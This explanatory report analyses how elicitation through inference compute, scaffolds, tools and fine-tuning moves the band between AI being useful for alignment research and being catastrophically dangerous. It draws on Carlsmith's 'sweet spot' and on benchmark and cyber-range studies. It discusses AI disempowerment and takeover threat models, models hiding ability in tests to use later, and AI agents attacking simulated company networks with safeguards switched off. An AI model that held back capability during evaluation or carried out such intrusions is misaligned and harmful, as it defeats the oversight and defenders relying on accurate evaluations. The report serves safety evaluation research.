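# How capability elicitation moves the thresholds at which AI becomes useful for alignment research and becomes dangerous

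## Two thresholds and what elicitation does to them

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show what it can do. A developer who has just finished training a language model does not yet know how good it is at chemistry or at finding flaws in software. Its performance depends on how long it may work on a problem, which programs it may run and what further training it gets.

Elicitation matters to AI safety because some researchers hope that AI will take over much of alignment research before it is strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, is slow, and few people do it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, discussed this hope in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Without any slowdown, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to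 overthrow the government within a year. He thinks no single current approach gives better than even odds of controlling such a system, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution themselves.

### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith named the idea in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". His "sweet spot" is a zone of capability that meets two conditions. First, the strongest AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, if people succeed in eliciting this capability. Second, these AIs have no way of disempowering humanity with a non-trivial chance of success.

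Carlsmith makes the second condition relative to countermeasures, the steps people take to restrict what an AI could get away with, such as better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI activity and defences against biological weapons. The danger limit therefore depends on a model's surroundings as well as the model itself, so the same model could fall inside the zone in a well-defended world and outside it in a poorly defended one. Better countermeasures widen the zone, and AI labour can help to build them. Useful work can also continue past the limit, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people rely on them to choose not to.

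Carlsmith suggests that if society can slow AI development only for a limited time, it is best to do so in this zone. During an earlier pause, AI could not yet help much, and a later one would mean working with systems that could already disempower everyone. He does not think the argument is decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice at coordinating, and a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment deserves suspicion.

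Carlsmith also lists ways the zone could fail to help. It might not exist, if AIs become able to disempower humanity before, or as soon as, they become radically useful. It might be so narrow that developers pass through it too quickly to benefit. Or it might be wide enough, but people might still fail to elicit the useful work. The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as he understands it, rejects the whole approach because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans, probably with enhanced intelligence, make radical progress on alignment.

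In this report, the *band* is the range of model strength in which AI is useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. This definition covers fewer uses than Carlsmith's zone, since he also counts uses such as helping governments to coordinate, and he allows that different uses may have different zones. But it covers more kinds of catastrophe, including those that people cause with a model's help as well as those an AI causes by itself.

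### Elicitation and its forms

Elicitation is any work on or around a trained model that brings out abilities it already has or can gain with little effort. The simplest method is to give the model more *inference compute*, the computing it uses while it works on a task. This is usually counted in tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes. With more compute, the model can reason for longer, try another approach and check its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* points out that most evaluations of AI agents reduce capability to a single number, which doesn't show how much compute the evaluators let the agent use.

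A *scaffold* is the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools, keep notes and retry. Some scaffolds split a job among several copies of the model, while others have it write many candidate solutions and then choose one. *Tools* are what the model can use through a scaffold, such as a calculator, a web browser, a computer for running code and, in some cases, laboratory equipment.

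*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself, through further training on far less data than the original training used. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for training that makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely, and "creation" for training that extends that reach. This distinction matters for understanding what a model learned, but less for placing the band, because a model that an attacker can cheaply give a dangerous skill was not safe to hand over, whether or not it already had the skill.

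These methods can serve good or bad purposes. The AI Security Institute calls for shared elicitation practices to bring out models' full capabilities, "both beneficial and dangerous".

### Compute-equivalent gain

A bigger token allowance and a web browser are hard to compare because they help on different tests, which use different scales. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement.

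1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p\* of a model trained with the same compute, now with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If a model with a browser answers factual questions as well as a model without one that took five times the training compute, the browser's gain on those questions is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. These results often allowed only a lower bound. If a small enhanced model beat a large plain one, for example, the gain had to be greater than the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had estimated gains above 5, and some above 20.

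A gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because more training tends to improve performance on all tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. The same elicitation method can therefore have different gains for alignment research and for building a weapon, so the two gains need separate symbols.

### The edges in symbols

This report introduces its own notation, in which x is *bare model strength*, the strength of a model before elicitation, measured in powers of ten of training compute. A model at x = 26 has ten times the compute of a model at x = 25. Training methods improve, so the same compute produces a stronger model each year, and x has to assume a fixed standard of method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) accounts for this with a multiplier A that converts training compute C into "effective"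 compute. In those terms, x = log₁₀(A × C).

What counts towards x is partly a matter of convention. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act and was then a reasonable proxy for capability, but it has since become a worse one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect this difference because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring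 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The sensible way to draw the line is by cost, so that reinforcement learning on a scale only a large developer can afford counts towards x, and fine-tuning at a small fraction of the training bill counts as elicitation.

Now let R(x, e) be the usefulness for alignment research of a model of strength x under elicitation e, and D(x, e) its dangerous capability. Both rise with x, and each has a threshold. The danger threshold is the level at which catastrophe becomes possible given the countermeasures in place, so better countermeasures raise it. The usefulness threshold is a choice. In a later essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith concentrates on AI that safely does all the field's cognitive work at or above the level of top human experts. He adds that AI short of this standard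 would still help, for instance by producing evidence of danger. The threshold can be lower for a plan that needs only such help.

The *lower edge* L is the value of x at which R reaches its threshold under the developer's own elicitation. The *upper edge* U is the value of x at which D reaches its threshold under the strongest elicitation anyone can apply. The band is the range between L and U.

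Write L₀ and U₀ for the places where the two edges would lie without elicitation. If a developer's elicitation is worth g_R powers of ten for research, a model at x performs like a plain model at x + g_R. Usefulness then reaches its threshold when x + g_R = L₀. The same reasoning applies to danger, with a gain of g_D, and so:

L = L₀ − g_R

U = U₀ − g_D

width = U − L = (U₀ − L₀) + g_R − g_D

Each g is the base-10 logarithm of a compute-equivalent gain, so a gain of 5 gives a g of about 0.7, a gain of 10 gives 1, and a gain of 20 gives about 1.3. The table shows some cases with invented edges, L₀ = 26 and U₀ = 27.

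| Gain for research | Gain for danger | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 26.0 | 27.0 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 10× | 25.0 | 26.0 | 1.0 |
| 5× | 20× | 25.3 | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| 20× | 5× | 24.7 | 26.3 | 1.6 |
| 2× | 50× | 25.7 | 25.3 | no band |

Equal gains shift the band to weaker models without changing its width. The width changes only when the gains differ, and the change can be large. In the third row, the strongest model in the band has about 2.5 times the training compute of the weakest, compared with ten times without elicitation. In the last row, models become dangerous before they become useful enough, so no model is both useful enough and safe.

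The formula treats each gain as one number, although gains often depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues observe that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the same pattern for training methods with made-up figures, in which an improvement worth 1.1× at 10²⁰ operations might be worth 4× at 10²⁵. How much the band changes depends on the research gain at its lower edge and the danger gain at its upper edge, where the models are stronger. If elicitation followed Davidson's pattern and helped research and danger equally at every size, the band would still shrink by about a tenth, because the gain would be larger at the top than at the bottom.

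Equal gains in elicitation for research and for danger leave the width of the band between the two thresholds unchanged, but they shorten the time the strongest models spend inside it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the growth of effective compute from pretraining at more than tenfold a year, and cited an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after training added a further threefold. At tenfold a year, the strongest models would cross a band one power of ten wide in a year. Suppose that elicitation for research and for danger also improves threefold a year. Both thresholds then fall by about half a power of ten a year as the models advance, and the crossing takes eight months.

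A single scale of strength is a simplification. Two models with the same x can be good at different things, and one might be useful for alignment research while the other is better at biology. Carlsmith warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) against thinking of AI development in one dimension, because narrower or less agentic systems might deliver many of the same benefits without the usual dangers.

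### Whose effort sets which edge

The gains g_R and g_D depend on different people. The developer's own staff produce g_R, and they only need a set-up that gets good research out of the model, even if a cleverer one would have got more. The danger gain, g_D, is a maximum over everyone with access to the model, which may include a criminal group, a rival state that has stolen the model, or an enthusiast who finds a better scaffold a year after release. It may also include the model itself, if it can hold ability back in tests and use it later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that must produce an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Getting such a bound is harder than getting good work, particularly when elicitation is cheap. Davidson and colleagues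 found that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people who could never train such a model could afford to enhance one.

This difference complicates one reason for optimism. Carlsmith expects that AIs capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. If he is right, U₀ is at least as high as L₀, and a band exists, or only just fails to, when everyone elicits equally well. The band can still vanish if others are better at eliciting dangerous capabilities than the developer is at eliciting research. Carlsmith treats the failure to elicit good research from a capable model as a separate problem, and the formula shows why he is right to do so.

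A developer who elicits poorly raises the lower edge but doesn't move the upper one. With the same invented edges, suppose a 10× gain is available for both purposes. Outsiders achieve the full gain for dangerous uses, so the upper edge is at 26.0. If the developer achieves only 2× for research, the lower edge is at 25.7 instead of 25.0, and the band is 70% narrower. The developer would also underestimate the danger. Tests that achieve only a 2× gain would place the upper edge at 26.7, so a model at 26.4 would pass them even though it is already over the danger threshold when outsiders elicit it.

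## How inference compute raises what a model can do

Giving a model more tokens takes money but almost no skill, so a developer's staff and an attacker can both do it.

### Ways to use more tokens

In *serial* scaling, an AI agent uses a larger token allowance on one long attempt, in which it runs a command, reads the error message, tries a fix and carries on. In *parallel* scaling, the same allowance is split among several shorter attempts that share no information. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance becomes 65% over ten attempts. But each attempt has to be long enough to have some chance of success. If a job takes 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 10 million tokens will all fail, while a single attempt of 100 million may succeed.

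A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent making a long attempt soon fills that space with old commands and their output. Scaffolds deal with this by *compaction*, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and the summary replaces the original text. The agent can then keep going for tens of millions of tokens, though the summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

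The rules for submitting answers matter too. An evaluator may accept only one answer or allow repeated attempts. After each answer, the evaluator may tell the model whether it was right, which researchers call *oracle feedback*, or may only acknowledge it. Some real tasks have this feedback built in, such as running a program's tests or trying a stolen password on an account.

### The capability curve

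A test at one token budget gives a single point on a *capability curve*, which plots a model's success rate against the inference compute it may spend. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build the curve from individual attempts. Let s_i be 1 if attempt i ever produces a right answer and 0 if it never does. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the attempt had used when the right answer first appeared. The curve for one attempt is then a single step:

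S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The average over all N attempts gives the model's curve:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(t)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 3 million tokens, another succeeds after 20 million, and the other three never succeed. The success-rate curve is at 0% below 3 million tokens, 20% from 3 million to just under 20 million, and 40% from 20 million onward. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would report a 20% success rate.

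The largest budget in a test is its cap. To see whether a curve has flattened by then, McFadyen and colleagues compare success at the cap with success at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth at the token cap is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything under 1 point is classed as weak. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% at a cap of 50 million, growth at the cap is about 10 points. The 63% score is then a lower bound on what the model can do.

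The definition counts an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when nobody told the model which one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used. Counting any right answer suits an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, better than it suits work that is hard to check, which includes much of alignment research.

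### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with oracle feedback and five without. All attempts used the same simple scaffold. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, with five attempts per task. In total, the study covers twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

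For the five main benchmarks, they compared the largest budget they tried with the budget typical of published evaluations. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
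| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | jobs on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench show the same small gain for different reasons. On HealthBench, the largest budget was 625 times the typical one, but the extra tokens did almost nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, the largest budget was less than twice the typical one, because published evaluations already let agents run for up to 250 turns. TerminalBench's gain also seems small because its budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving on it at the budget cap.

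The choice of reference budget can therefore change what readers conclude. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains on the software benchmarks from the top of the typical budget range. The AI Security Institute, in its account of the same research, started from 1 million tokens and reported that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Someone who saw only the 1.3-point gain would think that typical tests had captured nearly all of the models' ability, while someone who saw only the 25% would think the tests had missed much of it.

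The FrontierMath result is the least reliable of the large gains. The test used twelve problems, so each one changes the score by about 8 percentage points, and the gain varied a great deal between models.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting a model submit further answers added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. A larger token budget would not help a model in that state, although a different scaffold might.

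The cyber results suggest that models can do more than the tests measured. The first test has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that the model attacks in 32 steps. Three of five models were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which could get no further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

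### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to estimate how models would have done if each budget had been split among ten shorter attempts. The share of tasks with at least one success rises from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Models can answer the questions in these two benchmarks without working through a series of actions. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting adds only 3 points, and only when the total budget is close to the cap. Newer models gain less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the most recent do worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

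*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared repeated short, independent attempts with a single attempt by a reasoning agent on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. At equal cost, the repeated attempts did better for every model and difficulty level. A contest problem is short and self-contained, so each attempt has a fair chance of success and gains little from long exploration. In a network attack, by contrast, each step depends on what earlier steps made possible.

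Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the difference in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at individual tasks. For a given model and task, successful attempts tend to use similar numbers of tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on a single task therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the token budget grows. It stays close to zero below some budget, then rises quickly, then flattens. Ten attempts that all stop below that budget are hardly more likely to succeed than one. Across a benchmark, success rates rise at different budgets for different tasks, so the average of many S-shaped curves can look like a smooth, steady climb. The straight line then partly reflects the mix of tasks, and a benchmark with a gap in its range of difficulty could show a plateau even though the model has not reached its limit.

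Newer models make better use of large budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. On the capture-the-flag tasks, once a model had begun to solve any, later models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Humanity's Last Exam showed almost no such pattern. The AI Security Institute also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. Where the pattern holds, the gain from inference compute grows with bare model strength, which narrows the band.

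### Attacks on simulated networks

The clearest evidence on dangerous capability comes from cyber attacks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each, an expense that an attacker with one target avoids.

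Returns diminish even when each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, because each gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds 4 points, the next 4 points take another 10 million tokens, and the 4 after that take another 20 million.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) found the same pattern in longer attacks. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step The Last Ones and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and the operator needed no technical sophistication to do it. Newer models made a larger difference than extra tokens. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed an average of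 9.8 of the 32 steps, nearly six times the 1.7 completed by GPT-4o from August 2024. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

Newer models soon surpassed these results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them.

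The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50.

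A budget limit can hide much of what a model can do. If the institute had stopped every attempt at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 50% instead of 100%, and GPT-6 Astra would have scored even lower. At $40, both would probably have looked as harmless as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and allows that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

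Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. The test shows that the Astra models can find their own route through a hardened network, but not whether they could do so undetected.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

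Longer tasks need more tokens. The AI Security Institute compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. The comparison covers 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The relation is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if the exponent is 1, and five times as many if it is 0.7. As a rough guide, the institute puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour's work at millions and a week's work at billions. These figures can only be loose orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. A 40-hour week should need at most 40 times the tokens of an hour's work. The scatter around the trend is also large.

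Because of this relation, a fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first. Suppose that an hour of human work takes 2 million tokens and that the exponent is 1. With a cap of 2.5 million, a sufficiently capable model can finish tasks that take a human up to an hour and a quarter, but no model can finish longer ones. An evaluator who looks only at the scores will conclude that the model can't handle long tasks. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours by the institute's later estimate (Folkerts and colleagues had put it at 14), and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The same effect makes token caps a possible safeguard, if a developer can enforce them.

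Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an AI may use more tokens. The task may be bigger, just as a person would charge more for a bigger job, or the AI may use more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second makes the AI more expensive relative to a person. Redwood expects models to keep pace with people up to some task length and then to need ever more compute for each further gain. On tasks that are easy to check, for instance, a model might need eight times the compute to double the length of task it can do. METR (2026) likewise expects that, on most tasks today, extra spending stops helping an AI agent sooner than it stops helping a person.

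### Tokens converted into months of progress

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Security Institute uses an 80% success rate for its capture-the-flag tasks. In its study, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

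The token budget rose 20-fold and the time horizon 7-fold, so the budget per hour of human work rose about 2.9-fold. Under Redwood's distinction, most of the extra tokens went to longer tasks, and the rest reflect diminishing returns.

The institute had also estimated how quickly the horizon was growing. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This makes it possible to express the effect of the larger budget in months:

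1. The time horizon grew by a factor of 14 / 2 = 7.
2. That is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings.
3. At 4.7 months each, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months.

By this measure, a model tested with 2.5 million tokens performs roughly as well as a model from a year earlier would have with 50 million, if the older model had used the tokens equally well. In fact, newer models gain more from large budgets. For models released over the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that ratio also held for the longer trend, the doubling time at the high budget would be 4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months, and the same 2.8 doublings would take about 8 months, so a fair range for the effect is 8 months to a little over a year.

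These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more. AISI also made the 4.7-month estimate before it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. If progress has since sped up, the gain from the larger budget equals fewer months of progress, because the next generation of models would reach the same ability sooner.

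### Trading inference compute for training compute

The edges of the band are measured in powers of ten of training compute, although months are a convenient unit for a forecast. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates an exchange rate between training and inference compute. The work comes from a fellowship run by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a ban would be much less effective if people could make up for less training with more inference.

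Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the top ten scores in each group. More training compute gave higher scores at every token budget. More tokens also raised scores, but with diminishing returns, until scores levelled off. This happened with models from every period in the data, although newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

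On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with less training compute can reach the same score by using more inference compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 powers of ten of inference compute for one power of ten of training compute, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 powers of ten. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two powers of ten.

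At a ratio of 1.4 to 1, increasing tokens from 2.5 million to 50 million (1.3 powers of ten) is equivalent to increasing training compute by about 0.9 powers of ten. The calculation in months gives a similar answer. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, 8 to 13 months of progress equals 0.7 to 1.1 powers of ten. The agreement is partly luck, since one estimate comes from hacking tasks and the other from science questions. But both suggest that a 20-fold increase in tokens is equivalent, very roughly, to a tenfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who tests with 2.5 million tokens when an attacker can use 50 million would then place the upper edge about one power of ten too high.

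The exchange rate cannot hold indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla considers the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At 1.4 to 1, this would take about 16,000 times as many tokens, and in these data the scores level off well before that. The plateau is weaker evidence for other kinds of task, because the benchmarks are mostly science and mathematics questions that a model answers once. The cyber tests, for example, give a model constant feedback. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, and its training compute figures for most commercial models are estimates. Counting tokens also overstates the computing required, because a smaller model uses less for each token.

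The exchange rate also varies with the task and the size of the model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models from the same release, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, where the smaller model already does well, it gained more than the larger one. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks. If dangerous tasks are among the hard ones, extra tokens will increase the danger most for the strongest models, and estimates of the gain based on smaller models will be too low.

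## What scaffolds and tools add

Extra tokens help an agent only if a program turns its text into actions. A language model by itself only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is the program that carries out the model's actions and keeps information between calls.

### Inside an agent

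Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the task, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a line of text in an agreed format, such as a command that runs the tests. The scaffold executes the call and adds the output to the next prompt. The model reads the error message, opens the faulty file, edits it and runs the tests again. Researchers call this basic loop ReAct, short for "reason and act".

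A model needs memory for longer jobs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a model receives only what the scaffold passes to it, so it can't use anything the scaffold drops from the record.

Some scaffolds also choose among candidate actions. In METR's Triframe (METR, 2026), one copy of the model gives advice on strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. A scaffold also has to handle failures, for example by resending a request that timed out, returning a garbled tool call with an error message, or ending the attempt.

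Only some parts of a scaffold give the model something it lacks. Tools do, because a model can't work out the contents of an unseen file by reasoning. Memory does too, because it lets the model handle tasks that involve more text than it can read at once. Prompts, call formats and retries mostly remove obstacles to tasks the model could already do. Choosing among candidate answers gets the model's better ideas used more often, but it adds new ability only if the rater has knowledge that the model proposing them lacks.

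Evaluators can find it hard to tell an obstacle from a missing ability. Under METR's guidelines, they correct easily fixable failures during a test. METR warns that evaluators can overrate a model by excusing a real weakness, or underrate it by missing a fixable fault.

If scaffolds mostly remove obstacles, they should matter less as models learn to avoid those obstacles on their own. Tools won't necessarily lose value in the same way.

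### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Inference cost |
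|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browser for factual questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a programming agent | over 10 | none | about 80× |
| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

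The scaffolding gain is less impressive given that the agent used about 80 times as much inference compute. At the exchange rate of 1.4 powers of ten of inference compute for one of training compute, that increase alone would be equivalent to roughly 20 times the training compute. The comparison is loose because the rate comes from later models and other tasks, but the scaffold may have helped mainly by letting the model use more tokens. The browser's gain required no extra inference compute.

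In 2024, METR measured such gains by giving 195 tasks, from repairing servers to answering science questions, to agents built on successive versions of GPT-4. With a basic scaffold that only let the model run commands and Python code, the raw pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced an improvement of about the same size.

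METR then tried to improve the same model's performance by adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, so a poor scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is.

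The study is good evidence that a raw pretrained model looks much weaker than it is, but weaker evidence that little remains to gain once the developer has trained a model to act as an agent. METR chose tasks on which these agents were likely to differ, which may exaggerate all the gains, and it spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. But the study may also have missed further gains, and METR expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service, and the tasks were not especially close to dangerous uses, for which OpenAI had probably done less tuning.

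Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a hacking benchmark on which earlier testers had reported success rates of up to 40%. Their colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work on the agent. So a small average gain across general tasks can coexist with a very large gain in a narrow field where somebody works on improving the agent.

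### The same model in different scaffolds

Recent results on software tasks fit the idea that better models need less help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gathered published coding benchmark scores for the same models under different scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23% to 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 34% to 54%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. Scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ, but the odds of success also varied less for Opus. The best scaffold gave roughly double the odds of the worst for the two older models, and odds about a quarter higher for Opus. However, the Opus range covers only three scaffolds, all of which may have been good.

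METR reached a similar result with time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared them with its own general scaffolds. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

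The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* takes the opposite view, attributing much of the improvement in practical coding during 2025 to Claude Code and Codex. It faults METR for testing models in its own scaffold. METR's comparison partly answers this criticism, since Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's scaffold on its tasks. But METR notes that people mostly use these tools interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas its test agents work alone. So a scaffold could make a programmer far more productive without enabling the model to finish longer tasks unaided.

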